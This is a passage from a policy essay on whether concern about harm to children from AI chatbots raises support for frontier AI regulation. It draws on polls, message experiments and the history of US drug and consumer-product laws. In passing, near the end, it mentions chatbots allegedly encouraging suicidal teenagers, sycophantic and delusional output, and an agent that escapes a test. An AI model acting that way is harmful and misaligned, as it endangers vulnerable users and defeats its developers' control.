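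Not every law was scaled back. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which, according to Zweifel-Keegan, include mimicking a romantic partnership and telling a child that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going. The rule governs how a product behaves, so a company has to do more than publish a protocol, but it applies only to companionship.

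Delaying a children's law and passing a narrow one have different effects on policy about catastrophic risk. If a law were delayed from 2025 to 2027, legislators would know about the Hugging Face breach and might add provisions on autonomous agents. A narrow law passed in early 2026 was too early to respond to the breach. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who opposed Hawaii's bill, feared that such laws would leave legislators feeling "like they did their job". He was worried about children, but a legislature that believes it has dealt with AI also has less reason to return to the subject to regulate frontier models. Legislators in California and New York have kept working on AI so far. Both states passed chatbot laws in 2025 and, Zweifel-Keegan reports, were already considering more.

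## Whether concern for children raises public support for broader AI regulation

Legislators who have passed one chatbot law are more likely to take up AI again if their voters still want them to. Large majorities of Americans favour both protecting children from AI and regulating the technology more broadly, so it seems plausible that concern for children raises support for broader regulation. But nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether hearing about harm to children makes people more willing to regulate frontier developers.

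Campaigners often merge three claims: that people worry about what AI does to children, that those people also favour broad AI rules, and that raising the subject of children causes more people to favour such rules. Polls can measure the worry and, if they put both questions to the same people, how far it overlaps with support for broad rules. The vehicle theory depends on the third claim, which an ordinary poll can't establish because people who have heard a lot about chatbot deaths differ in other ways from people who haven't.

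### Polls on children and on broad rules

Worry about children is the easiest of these to document. Transformer reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children ahead of growth in the tech sector. The figure probably comes from a September 2025 survey of 2,000 voters by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and child welfare. The institute lists that survey in *The Artificial Politics of AI* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), alongside a headline about a "9-to-1 margin". As Transformer describes the question, respondents had to choose between protecting children and growing the industry, so someone who chose children could still oppose every other kind of AI regulation.

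The institute also polled voters on preemption. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) covers its June 2025 poll on the ten-year moratorium then before the Senate. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) covers a second poll that November, when Republican leaders wanted to put preemption in the defense bill. The institute has a stake in these results because it had publicly warned against preemption. It acknowledges this position in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies) and says there that it tried to word its questions neutrally. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has a similar interest in the results of *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026). But it mostly made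 respondents choose between an option and the strongest objection to it, which is a harder test for its own side than a plain question about support.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toscano and Bailey, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support for legislation that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | Opposed by about 3 to 1 |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Support for adding a ban on state AI regulation to "a military spending bill" | 57% opposed, 19% in support |
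| Institute for Family Studies, December 2025 | 6,200 voters, with extra respondents in six states | Regulating AI and penalising AI companies for harms | Most in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary review of AI | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Standards led by government or by companies | 62% government, 24% companies |

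According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Gallup similarly found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development.

The two preemption polls allow a rough check on whether concern for children raises support for AI regulation. Between June and November 2025, the Raine family sued OpenAI, Reuters published Meta's chatbot guidelines and Megan Garcia testified in the Senate. If that news had made many more people want regulation, opposition to preemption should have risen, but it outnumbered support by about 3 to 1 both times. The check is weak because a change of up to about five percentage points could be chance with samples of this size. The questions also differed, and some people may have objected in November mainly to putting preemption in a military bill.

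Neither question mentioned an exemption for children's laws, which President Trump's order and the FRONTIER Act later included, so the polls measured opposition to a version that sponsors soon abandoned. Nearly a quarter of voters in November neither supported nor opposed even that version, so many had not yet formed an opinion.

Common Sense Media had commissioned its own poll on the moratorium from Echelon Insights while lobbying the Senate to remove the provision. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, Jim Steyer argued that the moratorium would leave "families to fend for themselves". The National Parents Union likewise used a survey of parents to fight H.R. 7757, a House child-safety bill, in March 2026. Nearly all the demands in its *NPU Poll* (2026) were about children, such as content warnings and age verification, but it also wanted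 Congress to preserve state laws stronger than any federal floor, as frontier-oversight advocates do. These polls are better evidence of what the organisations wanted than of what persuades the public.

### Whether the same people hold both views

Totals from separate polls can't show whether people who worry about children are more likely to support broad AI rules. If 90% of people worry about children and 65% want mandatory review of AI, the share in the AI Policy Institute's poll, then at least 55% must hold both views. If all of the unworried 10% wanted review, only 61% of the worried would, so worried people would be less likely than others to support regulation. But the totals would be the same if none of the unworried and 72% of the worried wanted review, in which case worried people would be more likely to support it.

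Pollsters could settle this by reporting support for review separately among worried and unworried people. CBS News made a similar comparison in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). People who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Opposition to data centers may have turned people against AI, as the vehicle theory would predict for concern about children, or people who already distrusted AI may have objected to the data centers.

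In the British survey *UK Compass*, 2,774 adults chose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including child safety and independent oversight of AI, and they preferred safety on all six. This could mean that concern about one issue increases concern about another. A simpler explanation is that most people prefer caution about AI whatever the subject, in which case child-safety campaigns have fewer people left to persuade.

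The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a similar general preference among American voters. When shown quotations without the speakers' names, they agreed more strongly with Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Trump voters in Republican states also favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. This finding may matter more than another national majority because Republicans supplied most of the push for preemption. However, the institute itself opposes preemption, which is a reason for some caution.

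If broad support is already this high, the campaigns may do more to make people care strongly than to change their minds. A voter who favours mandatory audits but never thinks about them puts no pressure on a senator. The LessWrong essay cites research on nearly 1,800 policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on American policy. The essay argues that this finding describes issues the public isn't watching, and that politicians behave differently once an issue decides votes. So it matters whether AI decided any votes in 2026, and whether concern for children was the reason.

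### The November 2026 exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major factor. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares this total of 56% with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. The question, as Lundry reports it, combines AI with data centers and does not mention children, chatbots or rules for frontier developers. Voters who wanted more data centers could also have called the subject crucial.

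The share who called the subject important also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Lundry describes a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, dated October 29, which OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI needs data centers, so it had an interest in a low number, but the random split means that the 24-point gap came from the wording. If NBC's question inflated the answer by as much, the true share would be about a third of voters.

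AP's voter poll, which Lundry also cites, is closer to the lower figure, with about one in four voters calling AI data centers "crucial". In the same TrueDot survey, only 3% said data centers were the most important issue in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that in an NBC poll that October, 3% also named them as the country's most important issue. The article considers even 3% a big change, because practically nobody would have said so in 2024, and argues that data centers hurt Republicans. Lundry thinks voters were really angry about the cost of living. But both trace opposition to data centers largely to electricity prices. Higher bills were the leading worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI itself.

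The exit polls therefore show that AI's local costs had become an election issue. They don't show whether concern for children led people to vote for oversight of frontier AI, because none of the reported questions tested this.

### Existential-risk messages and present harms

Message experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to messages, so if the groups are large enough, the message is the only systematic difference between them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this method to test the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms.

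The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

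Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, a 5% threshold would still produce three or four false positives, so the last column gives probabilities that they adjusted for the number of tests.

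| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
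| Seriousness of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the May experiment, where people rated those harms 0.42 lower in seriousness. That drop just missed the 5% threshold after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In all conditions, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

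The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result for the general view that worries about AI reinforce one another. The experiments support a more modest conclusion, that one worry did not weaken another. The best evidence for reinforcement is the rise of 0.18 in February, when reading about catastrophe also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The June result was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

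Hoes and Gilardi also tested the reverse of the effect that matters for child-safety campaigns. They told people about catastrophe and measured concern about present harms, whereas the vehicle theory says that telling people about a present harm raises support for rules against catastrophe. A result in one direction doesn't imply the same result in the other. Concern about present harms was already strong, so a message about extinction had little chance of displacing it. Concern about catastrophe is weaker and less familiar, so a message about a child's death could strengthen it by making AI companies look careless, or weaken it by drawing attention away.

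The experiments are an imperfect test of the question about children for other reasons too. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, not chatbots that befriend teenagers. They finished collecting data four months before Garcia's lawsuit. Their main results concern beliefs about risk, which may not translate into support for a law.

Their public data might still show whether headlines about present harms raised support for regulation. One group read only about immediate risks, and the May experiment measured support for AI governance and policies, though the article's main text reports no result for that measure. Even a clear result would not show whether stories about children have the same effect, or whether the support extends to regulating frontier developers.

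### Messages about children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk the least. According to *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the study was a joint project of CFG, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, three organisations that want to know how to mobilise the public. The result explains why a frontier-safety group might want to talk about children, but it doesn't show what the audience would then support. A parent moved by a story about a chatbot might call a senator about age checks and have no interest in a model's safety plan.

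The British group Social Change Lab ran a larger trial in March 2026, which the LessWrong essay describes. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On the index used, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial did not include children's use of AI companions.

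The essay's author expects companions to score much higher than 38 once children are involved, partly because 69% of parents in five countries worry that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. That may well be right, but the author also warns against assuming that people will act on their worries, and this warning applies to the parents' figure too. Job losses, for example, ranked high as a concern in another survey but only moderately in the trial. The author calls the overlap between rules against narrow harms and rules for frontier AI the least proven part of their argument.

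In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all four audiences. It starts with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face breach and ends with catastrophe. Frontier AI campaigners could use the sequence immediately. But focus groups are small and have no control group, and harm to children was one of five current problems at the start of the sequence. The breach had been in the news for only days when the first groups met, and it may account for most of the sequence's effect.

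No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a message about harm to children and then measured their support for oversight of frontier AI. According to the LessWrong essay, no representative US trial has tested what mobilises people on AI.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could fill the gap with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read one of four texts. The first would be a short account of a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot. The second would describe a catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and the third would combine the two. The fourth would be a neutral text about AI, such as an article on its use in weather forecasting. All four should be the same length, or the combined message would have an unfair advantage. A neutral text is better than the blank control that Hoes and Gilardi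 used, because reading anything about AI might change people's answers.

Everyone would then answer the same questions about frontier oversight. The questions should describe actual proposals, such as requiring companies that train the most capable models to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents, or allowing the government to block a release. A general question about "AI regulation" would not show whether people support frontier oversight, because those who had just read about a teenager's death could say yes while thinking only of chatbots.

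The size of the groups depends on the smallest effect that campaigners would care about. Suppose that 60% of the neutral group support a frontier rule, which is near the bottom of the range of 59% to 78% that the AI Policy Institute got from eight wordings of a question on oversight. Suppose also that the child-safety message raises support to 65%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. The number of people they need in each group is then approximately

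(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary within the two groups, and 0.05 is the difference in support. Rounding up gives 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 6,000 per group.

The researchers would have to name their main comparison in advance, and the obvious choice is the child-safety message against the neutral one. Comparing the combined message with the catastrophic-risk message would show whether adding child safety helps a campaign about frontier AI. It would be harder to test whether the two subjects together raise support by more than the sum of their separate effects, because detecting an extra five points would take about 3,000 people per group.

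A study large enough to answer this question would be affordable. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, 6,000 people would cost about $50,000. By comparison, the LessWrong essay reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes the AI industry's main political fund. The proposal also shows why small studies can't answer the question. It planned eight conditions of about 200 people each, and groups of that size would reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points or more.

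If the vehicle theory is right, people who read about the teenager will support frontier rules more than the neutral group does. To test the diversion theory, the researchers should also ask participants which law Congress should pass if it has time for only one, a chatbot law for minors or safety rules for the most capable models. The child-safety message could raise support for both laws and still lead people to choose the chatbot law over the frontier law. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted, which matters because legislators respond to lasting opinion.

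One message can't reproduce two years of news, and many participants will already know about chatbot deaths and the Hugging Face breach. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more story and probably understate the campaigns' total effect. Researchers could ask participants beforehand what they had heard, and compare those who knew little with those who knew a lot. They could also repeat the experiment with state legislators or their staff, as Malhotra and colleagues included officials in their work on environmental programmes, although they would struggle to recruit 1,500 of them per group.

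A second experiment could test bills instead of messages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of proposed AI rules that differed in their purpose (people's safety or innovation), who wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Researchers could give each proposal a frontier safety plan, a child protection plan, both or neither. The difference in support between proposals with only a frontier plan and proposals with both plans would show how many voters Utah's HB 286 gained from its provisions on children.

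The same survey could test the child-protection exemption at almost no extra cost. Half the respondents would answer the Institute for Family Studies' question about blocking state AI laws as it stands, and the other half would answer a version that leaves laws protecting minors in force. If opposition fell from 57% to 40%, sponsors of preemption would have good reason to think an exemption could divide the public. If opposition barely moved, most opponents would have reasons other than children for keeping state AI laws, and the exemption would help the sponsors much less.

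## When harm to children produced broad rules for drugs and products, and when it did not

Congress has responded to the deaths of children many times. In the case of drugs and household products, some deaths led to rules for a whole industry, while others led to a single change to a single product. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, note that scholars now commonly say regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. On this view, a dramatic event alarms the public, and elected officials respond with rules. The theory explains why a law appears but not how much it covers, which is what matters to anyone hoping that chatbot deaths will lead to rules for frontier models.

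Three conditions might explain the difference: whether legislators already had a broad bill in draft, whether an agency could already run a broad rule, and whether the scandal had the same cause as the problem the broad rule addressed. The six cases below test these conditions, and three of them ended in broad laws and three in narrow or partial ones.

### Contaminated antitoxin and the Biologics Control Act (1902)

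In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum made from horse blood. In 1901 a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after a hospital gave her antitoxin as a precaution. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod 2002) describes how city investigators traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which had contracted tetanus. Two officials had let some of Jim's serum go out anyway, and 12 more children died. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

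Doctors and journalists had called for standards, but no bill was pending. Junod, the historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes that before 1901 "nothing lay on the table but talk". The Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed a law, and the District's commissioners took it through the committees that handled the capital's affairs. The federal health service already had a laboratory in Washington that was making serum from horses, but Congress did not consult the service about the bill.

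President Theodore Roosevelt signed the act on July 1, 1902, less than a year after the St. Louis deaths. It required a license to make serums, vaccines or similar products for sale across state lines, and it required expiration dates on the products. The act therefore covered many products that had hurt nobody, though it did not cover ordinary medicines.

The lack of controls was common to the whole field. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* explains that local establishments produced antitoxin with no central or uniform controls. A rule about tetanus in diphtheria antitoxin would not have made smallpox vaccine safer, so Congress had good reason to regulate how all such products were made. Opposition was also probably weak, because the industry was young and firms with good laboratories could gain from a law that shut out careless rivals.

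### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938)

Sulfanilamide was an effective new drug against streptococcal infections, and patients took it as a tablet or powder. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version in 1937 by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

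Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which made the label false. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no case. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

The agency also had a bill, by then more than four years old. David Cavers, a law professor who had advised on the first draft, gives its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. FDA officials supplied most of the ideas, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill in June 1933. It covered food, drugs, cosmetics and advertising, but it didn't require companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had been told to keep the FDA as an agency that detected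 violations after they happened, and Cavers thought a more ambitious system had no chance of passing. He concedes that the elixir disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions.

The deaths changed that part of the bill. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced proposals on new drugs, and Chapman's became part of the main bill, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the government an application with its safety tests, the drug's composition and a description of how it was made. The application took effect after 60 days unless the government postponed or refused it. The rule applied to every new drug, whether for adults or children and whatever the solvent.

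The tragedy theory fits the new-drug section much better than it fits the rest of the act. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the struggle was over whether it would be strong. Most of the public knew nothing about the bill. He found that the New York Times put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

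Reformers kept losing on other subjects after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the FTC, whose orders Cavers thought too weak to deter anyone. Three months later the House voted for a procedure that would have let any of more than 80 district courts block a food or drug regulation nationwide. Apple growers wanted it because they feared limits on poisonous spray residues. Negotiators from the two chambers softened it only at the end. The elixir deaths therefore strengthened the provision that would have prevented them but did little for the others.

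The FTC's role shows that an existing agency can obstruct a broad bill as well as administer it once it becomes law. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA regulate even advertising that affected health, which killed the bill for that Congress. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, said that in his 23 years in the House, no one had lobbied more on any bill than the FTC's members had on this one.

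### Thalidomide and the drug amendments of 1962

The next broad drug law began as an attack on high prices. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began Senate hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much and were misled by advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. His bill, S. 1552, would have licensed drug companies, required the FDA to certify that every new drug worked, and forced companies to let rivals make their patented drugs for a fee after three years. The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1961) records hearings on the bill a year before thalidomide became an American scandal.

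Compulsory licensing was already in trouble. In a letter supporting the bill, President Kennedy wrote that it came from 28 months of investigation and hearings, but that the senators responsible for patents wanted more time to study the licensing idea.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries recommended for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, including missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it in the United States without better evidence of safety. But its American distributor had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and about 20,000 patients had taken them. The FDA linked 17 deformed babies in the United States to the drug. Kefauver told the press about thalidomide in July 1962 to revive his stalling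 bill.

The FDA drafted new provisions for the bill, and both chambers passed it unanimously on October 2. Companies now had to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, get FDA approval before selling it, and report serious side effects afterwards. They had to submit plans for human trials, and patients had to give informed consent. The FDA also gained control of prescription drug advertising, part of what reformers had lost in 1938. It had to review drugs that it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

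Time's *New Drug Law* credited the national shock over thalidomide, rather than Kefauver's three years of investigation, with getting the law passed. Even with that shock, the bill passed without most of the measures to increase price competition that the campaign had begun with, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy.

The new rules for trials addressed a cause of the scandal, because American patients had received thalidomide through unregulated trials. The requirement that drugs work was unrelated to the scandal, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* points out, the 1938 law had kept it off the American market. That requirement probably survived because it fitted into a review that the FDA already conducted, whereas lowering prices meant changing patent rights, and the industry had more to lose. So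 a scandal can help pass a provision unrelated to its cause if the provision was already in the bill and the agency could add it to existing work.

The broad rules also had a downside. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Opponents blamed the law for the drop, and some of the lost drugs would presumably have helped patients.

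### Refrigerators, medicine bottles and toys

**Refrigerators.** Household refrigerators once had latches that opened only from outside, and children who climbed into abandoned ones to hide suffocated. No broad bill on household products seems to have been pending, and no federal agency was responsible for their safety in general. The Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 gave the government a year to publish standards for devices that would let the door "be opened easily from the inside", in the words of the section that Counsel Stack's *Publication of safety standards in Federal Register* reproduces. The usual answer was a magnetic latch, according to CPSC's *The Purposes of the RSA*. (CPSC is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over the law in the 1970s.)

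The act covered only one part of a refrigerator, and only refrigerators made from October 1958 onwards. Older refrigerators stayed in use, and the CPSC recorded 96 deaths of children trapped in refrigerators after 1973, including eight in 1983. Rules on future AI models would have the same gap if they did not cover models whose weights people have already downloaded.

Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, after small children had been poisoned for years by aspirin, cleaning products and other household substances. The FDA already regulated drugs and hazardous household chemicals. The act let the government require packaging that children under five would find difficult to open. It covered a wide range of products but regulated only their packaging.

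In June 1970, a national commission that Congress had created to study product safety recommended a new agency with power over consumer products in general. Congress passed the packaging law that December without creating the agency. Congress then created the CPSC in 1972 and gave it responsibility for both the refrigerator and packaging laws. The narrow law may have reduced the pressure for a broad one, but if so, it delayed the broad law by less than two years.

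In 2006 a four-year-old in Minneapolis died after swallowing a metal charm made almost entirely of lead. The next year companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Lead paint on toys had been illegal since 1978, but nobody reliably checked for it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had the legal authority to enforce the ban but less than half the staff it had in 1980. Senators introduced a bill to strengthen the agency only after the recalls had begun.

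The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required independent laboratories to test products intended mainly for children of 12 or under, while makers of most other products could still certify their own. Other parts of the act applied more broadly. They raised the maximum penalties for unsafe products generally, protected whistleblowers across the industry and created a public database of complaints. Small manufacturers found the testing rules expensive, and Congress relaxed some of them in 2011.

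### How well the three conditions fit

| Law | Broad bill already in draft? | Agency able to run a broad rule? | Scandal from the defect that the broad rule addresses? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | No | Yes | Yes | All serums, vaccines and similar products |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Yes, but with no safety review before sale | Yes | Yes, for the section that Congress added | All new drugs |
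| Drug amendments, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes for trials, no for effectiveness | All new drugs, including those in trials |
| Refrigerator Safety Act, 1956 | No | No | No broad rule was on offer | One device on one product |
| Poison Prevention Packaging Act, 1970 | A recommendation | For some products | Partly | Many products, one remedy |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Only after the recalls began | Yes, but short of staff | Yes | Outside testing mainly for children's products; penalties for all |

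The presence of an agency with relevant expertise fits best, because all three broad laws had one. FDA officials also shaped the 1933 bill, wrote the thalidomide provisions, and put together an exhibition of dangerous products, the "Chamber of Horrors", to show the limits of the old law.

Having a bill already drafted helped in 1938 and 1962, but it was clearly not necessary in 1902. In 1938 the most important part was a new section that was not in the draft. The draft helped mainly because Copeland and Chapman could add the section to it instead of starting a separate campaign.

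The toy law is an awkward case for the third condition. The sale of untested goods is a general problem, and the CPSC had authority over most consumer products, yet Congress required outside testing mainly for children's products. One explanation is that a toy law can separate children from everyone else, because manufacturers know whether they are making toys. But adults and children took the same elixir, so it would not have been sensible to require testing of liquid medicines only for children.

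This suggests a fourth condition, that the law cannot protect children separately from adults. I think it explains the toy law better than the other three do, though six cases that differ in several ways at once can support almost any theory. The first two conditions also overlap, because an agency that can run a broad rule is likely to have people who can draft one.

### Scandals without a law

These six cases all ended in statutes, so they are a biased sample. Historians have no act to explain when a scandal leads to nothing, so the conditions may look more powerful than they are.

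Studying only the scandals that led to broad laws can make a drafted bill look like a near-guarantee of success. Suppose there were 50 scandals, that a broad bill was already in draft for 40 of them, and that ten led to a broad law, nine of those with a bill. A drafted bill would have preceded 90% of the laws, but 31 of the 40 bills would have failed. Having a bill would have raised the chance of a broad law from 10% to 22.5%.

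The history of the 1938 act includes failures of this kind. After the elixir deaths, the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, listed earlier harms that Ballentine quotes: deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, fatal liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen, and poisoning from thyroid and radium preparations. During much of this time, Congress had a bill that would have let the agency act against drugs that were dangerous when used as labeled. The agency was capable and the bill addressed the defect, so all three conditions were roughly in place, but Congress still passed nothing.

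The elixir killed about 100 people within weeks, and inspectors could trace the deaths to one product from one company. Chatbot deaths look more like Campbell's earlier examples, since they are spread over years, involve several companies and leave room for argument about what else contributed.

A better-known failure followed the murder of 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. A bipartisan plan to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. The gunman had used his mother's legally purchased weapons, so opponents could say that the proposal would not have stopped him. This is the kind of mismatch between scandal and remedy covered by the third condition, although the power of gun owners' groups would probably have made any federal gun law difficult to pass.

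### The conditions for chatbots

The first condition is closer to being met than in most of these cases. Congress has frontier bills in draft, and three states have enacted frontier laws. But the gap in the existing bills is the opposite of the one in the 1933 bill, which covered ordinary dangerous drugs but lacked the safety review that would have stopped the elixir. The main frontier bills would require work on cyberattacks and pathogens, which would not have helped Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. Sponsors who wanted to use their deaths to pass a frontier bill, as the elixir deaths were used to pass the drug bill, would have to add testing for harm to users. Marsha Blackburn's draft and Utah's HB 286 combined the two subjects in some form, and neither has passed.

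AI meets the second condition only weakly. It has no agency comparable to the FDA of 1937, which had a staff of chemists and three decades of experience in drug enforcement. The FTC's chairman prefers existing law to new frontier rules, whereas Campbell spent years asking Congress for more authority. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, but the department, which knows a great deal about weapons, has little experience inspecting commercial software.

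Everything then depends on how one describes the defect, and there are two reasonable readings.

One reading is that the chatbot companies released their products without adequate testing. Massengill made the same mistake when it checked what would help its product sell but not what it would do to patients, and the families allege much the same in their lawsuits. A remedy would then require developers to test a model for serious harms before release and show the results to someone outside the company, and it would not need to mention children or suicide.

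Such a rule could be as broad as the one for new drugs, and the list of harms could grow. The 1938 act required evidence only that a drug was safe, and the 1962 amendments also required evidence that it worked, using the same agency and the same application. Congress could likewise start with how a model treats a suicidal user and later add whether it helps someone attack a power grid, so on this reading the harm the first law covers matters less than the agency and review process it sets up.

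The chatbot companies did some testing, however, so the argument would be about whether they did enough. That is harder to settle than whether anyone had tested the elixir on animals.

On the other reading, misuse is a separate defect because it harms different people in a different way. The elixir harmed patients who took it as directed, and the chatbots allegedly harmed their own users, whereas a pathogen or cyberattack made with a model's help would harm strangers. The model may also be working well, since its competence is what makes it dangerous. A test for harm to users would not find this problem.

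Drug law supports this reading more than the first, because Congress has mostly dealt with misuse separately from safety. The Harrison Act of 1914 controlled narcotics years before the government reviewed new drugs for safety, and today the Drug Enforcement Administration polices illegal diversion while the FDA decides whether a medicine is safe for patients. Biological products followed the same course. The 1902 act made serums and vaccines safer for the people who received them, but over the next century regulation under it did not expand to protect against deliberate attack. Congress did not require laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register with the government until 2002, after mailed anthrax killed five people.

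The separation is not absolute. Once an agency exists, it can examine both kinds of harm, as the FDA does when it considers the risk of addiction and abuse in reviewing a painkiller. Loss of control can also fall under either reading. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager despite its developer's rules and an agent that escapes a test both show a company failing to control its model. A law that required evidence of reliable control could cover both, though it would still miss a model that follows a terrorist's instructions.

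Officials have so far only partly adopted the first reading. In December 2025, attorneys general requested audits meant to protect adults as well as children, but only against sycophantic and delusional output. This is roughly like expanding a rule about tetanus in antitoxin to cover serums but not other drugs.

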